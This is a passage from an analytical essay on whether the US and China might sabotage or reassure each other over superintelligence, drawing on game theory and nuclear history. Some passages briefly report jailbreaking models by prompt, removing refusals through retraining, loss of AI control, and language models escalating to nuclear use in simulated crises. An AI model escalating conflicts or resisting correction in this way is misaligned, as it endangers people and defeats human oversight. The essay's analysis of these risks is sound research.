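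The two sides disagree most about whether a threat of sabotage would be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese leader might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that a vague line can deter. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though it is unclear exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But if the threat protects the grid, it may also protect a large data centre, and the example would then weaken the case for MAIM.

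Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, delays American AI by at least six months. The estimate has three steps, and he gives arguments on both sides of each. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at 70 per cent, because he thinks Chinese awareness of AI will grow. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models can be scaled up to superintelligence, so China might be taken by surprise.

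Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out sabotage that causes such a delay. China would have little reason to trust American promises, since Washington has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as opposed to its core interests. But China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by stealing models. Delaney also estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the United States would then back down, since the public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. American leaders might instead see negotiation as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing.

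The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), and about a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Many of those cases would begin with cyberattacks, which Delaney thinks are far more likely than missile strikes. They need not end in war, so his figures are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and he warns that the steps affect each other, because China would be less willing to act if it expected a fierce American response.

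Someone who wanted the threat of sabotage to work might advise leaving AI companies short of the highest level of cybersecurity, an option Delaney lists, so that rivals could see what the companies were doing and would not need to bomb them. Someone who wanted the United States to stay ahead would instead advise protecting the data centres and promising severe retaliation.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

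States have considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes since the 1940s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners later concluded that an attack would set China back by only a few years. They also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify great risks.

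In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. But they would look closely at attacking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb the next month. The Americans had held back because they did not expect the bomb to give China a decisive advantage (low *q*) or an attack to stop the program for long (low *s*).

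In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might destroy China's nuclear sites. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China already had nuclear weapons, though few could reach far into the Soviet Union. Beijing dispersed its leaders, put its forces on alert and agreed to border talks. The Soviet Union did not attack.

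Historians still debate whether Moscow was serious or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. If it was bluffing, the bluff worked in the short term, but it also helped push China towards the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI might likewise bring about a pause but also create a lasting enemy.

Israel did attack in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israeli leaders believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence. The target was a single reactor above ground, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. So *L* and *s* were high and *C* was fairly low.

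The raid succeeded, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that it led Saddam Hussein to commit to the secret weapons programme that inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and American aircraft then bombed three of the sites, including one built into a mountain. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, replied with missiles. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

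On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, so the first attack had not settled the conflict. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres had become targets in a war that did not begin over superintelligence, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building it.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran, unlike China or the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The 1969 crisis is a closer match for those two countries, and it ended without an attack.

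These few cases suggest that states attack when the target cannot hit back hard. They are less reassuring about a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage, since neither the Americans in 1964 nor the Soviets in 1969 feared this from China. The targets were also physical sites that an attacker could find and count, whereas much of an AI programme is knowledge that researchers can take elsewhere. A country with a frontier AI programme but no nuclear weapons would be in more danger of an Osirak-style raid than China is.

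### Racing instead of attacking

A frightened state might try to deploy AGI first instead of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit, but if its AGI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, the catastrophe harms both states equally.

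Suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy can expect −30 (80 minus 100 minus 10), and the other can expect −100, because it suffers the same risk and gets none of the benefit. If neither deployed, both would get 0. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy can choose only between −30 and −100, so it races to deploy first.

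Doubling the harm from a catastrophe to 1,000 changes the figures to −130 and −200. Deploying first is still better by 70, because the larger catastrophe hurts both states equally. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Before the doubling, this range runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and afterward its upper end rises to 262.5. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

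Tan's result depends on each state's certainty that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the two sides choose before the race begins and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's model suits a race that is already under way, and may overstate the danger if governments can still see and influence each other's plans.

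The danger grows if each state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If each thought its own AGI had an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the perceived advantage of deploying first would be 120 instead of 70. Leaders who worried more about a catastrophe would have more reason to hurry if they trusted their own engineers more than the rival's.

States in Tan's model cannot attack each other, but its numbers can be extended to compare racing with sabotage. A state certain that its rival was about to deploy would gain 100 from sabotage that was sure to work, and 70 from deploying first. If sabotage worked only half the time, the state would gain 50 from it on average, before subtracting its drawbacks, and racing would look better. A low chance of successful sabotage may therefore make an attack less likely but a reckless race more likely.

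### Simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises with AI models as the national leaders. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which stronger models have since overtaken. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that did not have to match it. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

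No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led opponents to escalate in return than to comply, and conflict sped up when both sides' threats were credible. Hendrycks and colleagues expect credible threats of sabotage to produce restraint, so this result is weak evidence against their view.

Deadlines made a large difference. Nine games had no explicit time limit and twelve did. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. These results fit the theory, since a deadline resembles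 the closing window that makes preventive attack tempting, but they come from only a handful of games per model.

Human leaders might behave quite differently. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models also had nothing like a human leader's fear of losing their own family and cities. The simulations would be more relevant if governments relied on such models for advice, because a leader who already feared that time to act was running out might then get advice from a system that escalates under a deadline.

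## Could a state credibly show that it would not use superintelligence against others?

A government decides whether to attack a rival's AI programme partly by guessing what the rival would do with superintelligence. The rival can try to change that guess through reassurance, which would lower *t* in the attack condition. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States consider a strategy of restraint, in which it would persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could easily destroy them. They think this would be very hard if the adversaries were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but more achievable if the adversaries had doubts.

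An aggressive government has reason to make the same promises as a peaceful one. A promise becomes believable when a government that meant to break it would lose too much by making it. Scholars call such a promise or act a costly signal.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make its signals costly. It can tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs by spending something now that it cannot get back. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these differ in when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later behaviour, so two further combinations are possible. The AI examples here are illustrations.

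| | The state pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: delaying the training of a powerful model | Reducible cost: handing AI chips to another country, which destroys them if the state attacks |
| **It pays later** | Installment cost: an irrevocable commitment to fund outside audits of its AI every year | Tied hands: a public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, with disgrace for breaking it |

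Quek uses the example of an American nuclear base in a foreign country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it, at perhaps $260 million a year, is an installment cost. A bomb shelter is a reducible cost, because a state pays for it in advance and recovers some of the money if war comes, so building one signals a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the state recovers its costs by leaving its rival alone.

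Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint because they are the same whether or not the state later dominates its rival. They could still be useful if only a peaceful state would accept them, but an aggressive state would be more willing to, since avoiding an attack now lets it dominate later. Tied hands and reducible costs can be better signals because they make domination less worthwhile.

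In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of superintelligence, so this is only weak evidence that reducible costs deserve the most attention.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest model the problem as a four-step game between a leading state, which is heading for a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival.

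1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader makes a pledge and chooses how much it will lose if it breaks it.
3. The rival sees the pledge and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and hurts both states.
4. If the rival holds back, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to dominate.

Suppose each state loses 100 if there is an attack. Domination is worth 1,000 to an aggressive leading state and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival loses 1,000 if it is dominated. If the leading state gains its advantage and leaves the rival alone, both get 0.

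Now suppose the leader would lose 50 by breaking its pledge. If the pledge could prevent an attack, an aggressive leader would make it, wait, then break it and gain 950. A restrained leader would make the same pledge and keep it. The rival therefore learns nothing from the pledge. If it saw a 30 per cent chance that the leader was aggressive before the pledge, it still does. It expects to lose 300 by waiting and 100 by attacking, so it attacks.

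If the penalty for breaking the pledge were 1,000 or more, an aggressive leader would have nothing to gain by breaking it. The rival would still not know which kind of leader it faced, but it would be safe with either. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both kinds of leader behave alike.

A separating equilibrium, in which only a restrained leader makes the pledge, is harder to achieve because an aggressive leader must prefer being attacked now to making the pledge. This requires two things. Breaking the pledge must reduce the leader's payoff by at least 1,100, the value of domination plus the loss from the war. The leader must also expect to lose at least 100 if it gains an advantage and leaves it unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up and threaten it. Few governments would fear holding back later so much that they preferred a war today. Penalties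 for breaking a pledge are therefore more likely to work by making domination not worthwhile than by revealing which leaders are aggressive.

Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. The payment would have to exceed 1,100 to deter an aggressive leader, and a restrained leader would also refuse to make it, since it loses only 100 if attacked.

It is hard to think of any penalty that would amount to 1,000 on this scale for a superpower. Leaders who break public promises can lose support at home, but American voters may not mind if a president breaks a promise to an adversary and the country gains by it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) reviews experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a more hopeful survey experiment by Takei, which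 found that concern for international reputation can make assurances credible. But other countries' disapproval would matter less to a state that no longer needed them.

### When power and leaders change

A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A $1 trillion fine would equal about 3 per cent of America's current annual output, but only about 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

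Power shifts also make friendly behaviour harder to interpret. Yoder points out that a rising state has good reason to behave well while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have cooperated to keep its economy growing and avoid containment. Beijing would have the same difficulty judging an America on the way to superintelligence. Threats do not have this problem, because a state willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger.

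Yoder identifies two further reasons why reassurance is harder than making threats. Reassuring others often leaves a state more vulnerable, so even honest states hesitate. If the United States gave up AI for tracking Chinese submarines, it might lose the ability to track Russian ones. The other state may also misread the motive. An American chip ban might reflect worry about Chinese weapons or a wish to keep China poor, and a government that wanted to keep China poor would also say it was worried about weapons.

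By the same reasoning, the best evidence of a state's intentions is what it did when others could do least to stop it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, which counts in its favour. But it has also helped overthrow weaker governments, and Chinese leaders can give that record more weight.

A peaceful government can also become aggressive, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. In their model, the rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. With the numbers used here, that limit is 100 divided by 1,000, or 10 per cent.

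Suppose the leading state's government is certainly restrained now, but each year there is a 4 per cent chance that an aggressive one replaces it for good. The chance that this happens is about 8 per cent within two years and 12 per cent within three. A rival whose threshold for attacking lies between those figures could wait if it expected to catch up in two years, but would attack if it expected to need three.

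The 10 per cent limit applies when an aggressive government would gain from breaking the pledge despite the penalty. A penalty above 1,000 would deter the new government too, unless it valued domination more than anyone had assumed.

### Measures that need no new technology

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, because they do not think any single one would be enough. Diplomacy is the easiest. American officials could explain repeatedly, in many settings, what the United States wants from AI, and emphasise uses that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases. Chinese analysts could check whether different officials gave the same account and whether it matched what the government did. But private assurances are easy to give, and a president can abandon them at any time.

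Diplomacy is still useful because governments need channels to negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices, and because it lets Washington find out whether anyone believes its promises. It also helps a little with changes of government, because Beijing would have some warning if a new administration declined to repeat its predecessor's assurances.

Developers could also write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI should behave. The United States already accepted this principle in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Delaney suggests a clause that would forbid an AI from helping the United States overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a new AI without the clause.

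Foreign governments could read the published document and test a public model by asking it to plan a coup, but they could not test a secret military model this way. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests, and users have often gotten models to break their developers' rules with prompts alone. The government would also depend on private companies to write and apply the clause, and CSET warns that the companies' motives may diverge from the government's.

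A clause that could not fail or be removed would reassure rivals far more. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it extremely difficult or impossible for a state to dominate others. A state could give one by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or systems that have them but always refuse to use them against other countries. Nobody knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to believe that the state had no secret AI systems, and public satellite studies cannot rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of chips.

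A guarantee would also have to cover the AI's successors and its inventions. An AI that refused to design weapons might still discover a new material or a cheaper way to build rockets, and engineers could use either in a missile shield. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, describes the same difficulty with existing models, which are so general that a country can cheaply turn civilian ones to military use. This makes it hard to tell why another state is building them. And if an AI resisted changes to its rules, its makers could not easily correct it when something went wrong. Building in such resistance might reassure a rival about American intentions while making a loss of control more likely.

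Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms on AI chips that would enforce agreed rules about how people use them. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggest that a state might use these mechanisms to back a promise not to develop technology that would undermine others' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. They think the leading state would much rather guarantee others' sovereignty, if it could do so credibly, because it would then keep the technology. Other countries' engineers could examine the chips if the United States let them. But the mechanism may take several years to develop, and the United States could evade it by secretly making chips without it.

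A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Chinese analysts would know their speeches and votes but not their private advice, and the next president could replace them. Written rules on the government's use of AI would last longer. These rules could make misuse slower and more embarrassing by limiting who may use a model without its sovereignty clause, requiring audits whenever someone removes the clause, and requiring any change to the specification to be published.

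The Pentagon would probably put its most powerful AI-designed weapons in Special Access Programs, its system for protecting its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can now waive the normal reporting rules for a programme, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff learn about it. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression. Beijing could read the new rules but could not see the programmes. It might also take the rules as a sign that Washington expected to have such weapons soon.

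Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. If a US announcement meant to reassure Beijing cuts the second figure to 30 per cent but raises the first to 40, Beijing's estimate of the overall risk stays at 12 per cent, and the United States has revealed something about its weapons without reassuring it.

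War powers legislation is harder to reverse quietly. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have found ways around it, with the government arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest want Congress to insist on consultation before the United States uses force against a foreign state.

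The wording of such a law would have to account for AI. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or likely to last, more than a week. A disarming strike by autonomous weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no troops and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because the president can limit notice of a secret operation to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give no notice beforehand and explain later "in a timely fashion", a phrase that the White House and Congress have interpreted differently.

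A new US war-powers law would be public, and Congress would have to vote openly to repeal it. A Chinese leader might still doubt that it would protect China, since a president might ignore it and members of both parties want to compete hard with Beijing.

### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest also discuss more drastic arrangements, which they regard as speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today.

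Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it attacked. Money is a poor choice because the United States might wait until it got the money back and then attack, and because a much richer country would miss it less. One half-serious suggestion is to use historical artefacts, which superintelligence would not make more plentiful.

Chips are more promising. The United States could house a large number in a country over which it has little control, use them remotely, and leave them there indefinitely. Foreign governments could count the chips and see who guarded them. If the United States attacked another country, the host could destroy the chips at once, so to keep them the United States would have to seize them at the same time as it attacked.

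The host would have to be strong enough to resist American pressure and neutral enough for both sides to trust. Chips abroad are also exposed to other countries' wars, as Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed. And the penalty shrinks if the United States keeps building at home. If it put 20 of every 100 chips abroad and then quadrupled its domestic stock from 80 to 320, the share abroad would fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

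An active shield is a weapon that can be used only for defence, because it cannot fire until it detects an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The United States already builds limits into its nuclear weapons, with locks that stop individual officers from firing them without authorisation. But an active shield would have to restrain the government that owns it.

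Foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the limits were real and that nobody had removed them. The shields would also need to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with its other weapons. The United States could also fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked.

Missile defence shows another problem with active shields. Interceptors that fire only at incoming missiles can still help an attacker, because after an American first strike they would shoot down the missiles the victim launched in reply. To reassure a potential victim, the system would have to distinguish retaliation from a first strike.

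A simpler limit is geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that shuts itself off if it enters the adversary's airspace. The missile would only have to track its own location. But it could no longer be used to retaliate against that adversary, so the United States would be unlikely to accept this limit on its deterrent. Geofencing makes more sense for drones that guard a border.

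Automatic degradation would punish the United States for a first strike. If sensors detected one, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The rival would have to inspect the switch, and the United States could avoid the punishment by building other data centres without one. An enemy could also fake evidence of an American attack to trip the switch. Letting humans cancel the punishment would prevent such mistakes, but an aggressive government could also cancel it after a real attack.

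The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A punishment that depends on other governments is not fully automatic, because they can refuse to carry it out. Patell and Guest mention another partial precedent, Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who have had long-term access to American infrastructure. China may already be able to switch off some American systems, without any promise from Washington.

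### How much reassurance would be enough?

These measures look weak because the game assumes that the leader is certain to gain its advantage. A real rival would doubt that, and so would need less reassurance. In the earlier invented example, an attack has an even chance of success and an expected loss of 5, and the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated.

| Rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage | An attack pays only if the rival thinks the chance of hostile use is above |
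|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | It never pays |

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader would use an advantage against it, and will accept an overall risk of no more than 10 per cent. If the rival is certain that the leader will gain an advantage, the leader's restraint has to cut the 40 per cent to 10, which might take something as drastic as escrow. If the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader will gain an advantage, a cut from 40 to 33 is enough, and steady diplomacy with a few new laws might achieve that.

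Yoder suggests that a declining state might take some precautions against a rising one whatever the rising state promises, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. For China, that might mean building more missile launchers and continuing its own AI research. Both would make an American promise less important.

Reassurance about a leading state's intentions does not reduce a rival's fear that the state will lose control of its AI. In the invented example at the start, the chance of deliberate use was 12 per cent and the chance of a disastrous loss of control was 8 per cent, or about 20 per cent together. A pledge that halved the chance of deliberate use would reduce the total only to about 14 per cent. Allies already trust a state's intentions, but Hendrycks and Khoja think even they would be gravely concerned if it handed its AI research entirely to machines.

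Some measures address both fears. Better methods of getting AI to follow its specification would make a sovereignty clause more believable and a loss of control less likely. Foreign inspectors who checked a system for hostile uses might also notice that it was unsafe. But the United States would have to show them how its most powerful systems work, and the rival might learn from this how to build its own. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, acknowledges that costly signals create tensions between transparency and security.

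### The Soviet pledge of 1982

The Soviet Union tried to reassure other states with a promise in 1982 and with actions in 1988. In June 1982, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read a United Nations special session on disarmament a message from Leonid Brezhnev, which promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* reported that Moscow had said this before but never vowed it in an international forum. Brezhnev also offered to limit or ban any type of weapon "on the basis of reciprocity."

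NATO's leaders doubted Brezhnev's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to *It's Time for a U.S. No First Use Nuclear Policy*. The Soviet Union had changed nothing that NATO could see. Secret Warsaw Pact documents publicised by the National Security Archive (2005) include plans to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly to pre-empt the West. Armed forces keep plans for many contingencies, so this does not prove that Brezhnev was lying. But NATO could not have inspected the Warsaw Pact's war plans while the pledge was in force. Some 25,000 documents on the Pact's war planning reached the West German authorities when East Germany ceased to exist, according to a German Defence Ministry study republished by the Wilson Center.

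The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first also turned out to be easy to withdraw. NATO relied on the threat of first use because it thought its conventional forces were weaker. The Soviet Union did not have that reason, so it gave up little by making the pledge. After the Soviet collapse Russia became the weaker side, and it explicitly repudiated the pledge, as Belfer Center research describes. The United States might also drop a pledge if superintelligence changed its circumstances, though by making it stronger.

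In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) studied Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges and concluded that adversaries believe such a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state's forces cannot strike first. Neither condition is common. Relations between Washington and Beijing are not good, and for superintelligence, being unable to strike first would require something like a foreclosure guarantee.

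Even accurate information may not reassure a rival. East German spies obtained NATO's real war plans, which were essentially defensive. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* describes how East German and Soviet leaders took them as cover for a coming first strike. Chinese inspectors could likewise examine an American data centre, find nothing alarming and conclude that the dangerous work was happening elsewhere.

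### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, along with units equipped to cross rivers under fire, which an army would need to advance into West Germany.

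NATO could see whether Gorbachev made the cuts he had promised. The first tanks left Hungary by rail in April 1989, in front of journalists, and Western satellites could track the rest of the withdrawal. The cuts also reduced what a hostile Soviet government could do, since it would have had to bring the withdrawn divisions back first, and NATO would have noticed.

The announcement did not convince everyone in Washington. In January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was worried about a type shift, and predicted in April that Gorbachev would fail and that someone far more hostile to the West would replace him.

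Hardliners did try to seize power in August 1991. By then the last Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, although several hundred thousand remained in eastern Germany. If the plotters had won, they would have had a smaller force in central Europe than Gorbachev had in 1988. The withdrawals therefore protected the West somewhat against a change of government in Moscow, which a promise from Gorbachev could not have done.

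Besides sending a signal, the cuts saved money that the Soviet economy badly needed, so an aggressive government might have made some of them too. Western opinion changed more decisively later in 1989, when Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The Soviet Union was also in decline, so few people could think that it was waiting until it was too strong to resist, whereas a leading AI power would seem to be doing that.

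An AI power that wanted to copy Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions could move chips abroad or shut down data centres in view of satellites. But a government that gives up half its chips still has its models and can run them on new chips a year or two later, which is sooner than it could replace tank divisions.

### Is restraint naive, or a concession?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." The Soviet pledge of 1982 supports this claim, but only about verbal promises. Patell and Guest accept that the measures available today would probably not reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility. But they argue that such certainty is unlikely, and that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately.

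Distrust would also weaken the alternative, deterrence. Thomas Schelling observed that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes you won't shoot once they stop. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that halted its project would have to trust its rivals not to sabotage it anyway, and not to race ahead while it waited. A state that could never believe such assurances would have little reason to give in to its rivals' threats.

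Another objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a nuclear power would be terrible even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) makes a similar case for giving up disarming strikes on Russian or Chinese nuclear forces. If such strikes became feasible, or seemed to, Moscow and Beijing would respond in ways that left the United States less secure.

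America's allies may see a promise to respect China's survival differently. *No First Use* (Dodge and Payne, 2024) describes how allies, who depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence, have repeatedly objected over five decades when Washington showed interest in a no-first-use pledge. Such a promise would not stop the United States from defending Taiwan or Japan. But Chinese leaders might think that losing a war over Taiwan would bring down the party, and then count the defence of Taiwan as a breach. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what the promise covered, but Beijing would learn from an exact definition how far it could go without provoking a response.

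Patell and Guest worry that once the United States can make credible commitments, adversaries will have a stronger reason to pressure it into making others. If the Chinese government won a guarantee of its sovereignty by hinting at preventive war, it might next demand an end to chip controls.

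## Have talks and agreements made either side feel safer?

An agreement can make both sides give something up at once, while a state that makes a pledge on its own can only hope that its rival will respond. American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2023, and their presidents reached several understandings in 2026. An understanding can make a frightened government feel safer only if it changes what that government believes about its rival's lead, intentions or control over the rival's own AI systems. A deal that limits AI also requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to winning, and they may not.

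### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer to hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap* they argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence also make the race disastrous. If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals would have reason to attack a country before it finished building one, and a country that lost control of its superintelligence would be unable to defend itself against it. The few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy.

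They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. The table shows what one state gets, and the rival's payoffs mirror it. (Their printed table fits their argument only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first, so this one follows that reading.)

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each state therefore does what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

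In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do best by racing while the other held back. If the 2 in the table were 12, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 1. Trust would not help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would race to take advantage.

The 10 and the 2 are illustrations, and a worked example in the same paper requires far more trust. In that example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if it did not. It counts both outcomes as total defeat, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

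If winning the race brings a prize, the choice between racing and restraint can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose joint restraint is worth 1 to a state, a superintelligence that stays under its control is worth 1.2, and losing control is worth 0. If its rival holds back and the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 (0.9 × 1.2), so the state races. If the chance is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.96, so the state holds back. Two leaders who disagree only about how safe AI is could therefore make different choices, even if each expects the other to hold back.

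### Which game is it?

The best evidence on whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma would be what a government did once it was confident that its rival was not racing. American officials believe they are ahead, and in 2024 a congressional commission reported no Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Washington has not slowed down, which is what a prisoner's dilemma would predict. But officials may still expect China to race if it gets the chance, and in that case a trust dilemma predicts the same behaviour.

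A government could also offer to stop developing AI if its rival did, with inspections. A government that kept refusing such an offer, despite believing the inspections would work, would probably want to win. Neither president seems to have made this offer. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China agreed. He probably meant that governments should leave the industry alone, not that development should freeze, because he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails and wanted to preserve American leadership.

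The two governments' internal estimates of the risk of losing control of AI would also help, because whether racing alone is better than joint restraint depends largely on that risk. Neither government has published one.

Even clear cheating can be hard to interpret. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly built an enormous programme. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might have changed his mind earlier.

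### Human control of nuclear weapons

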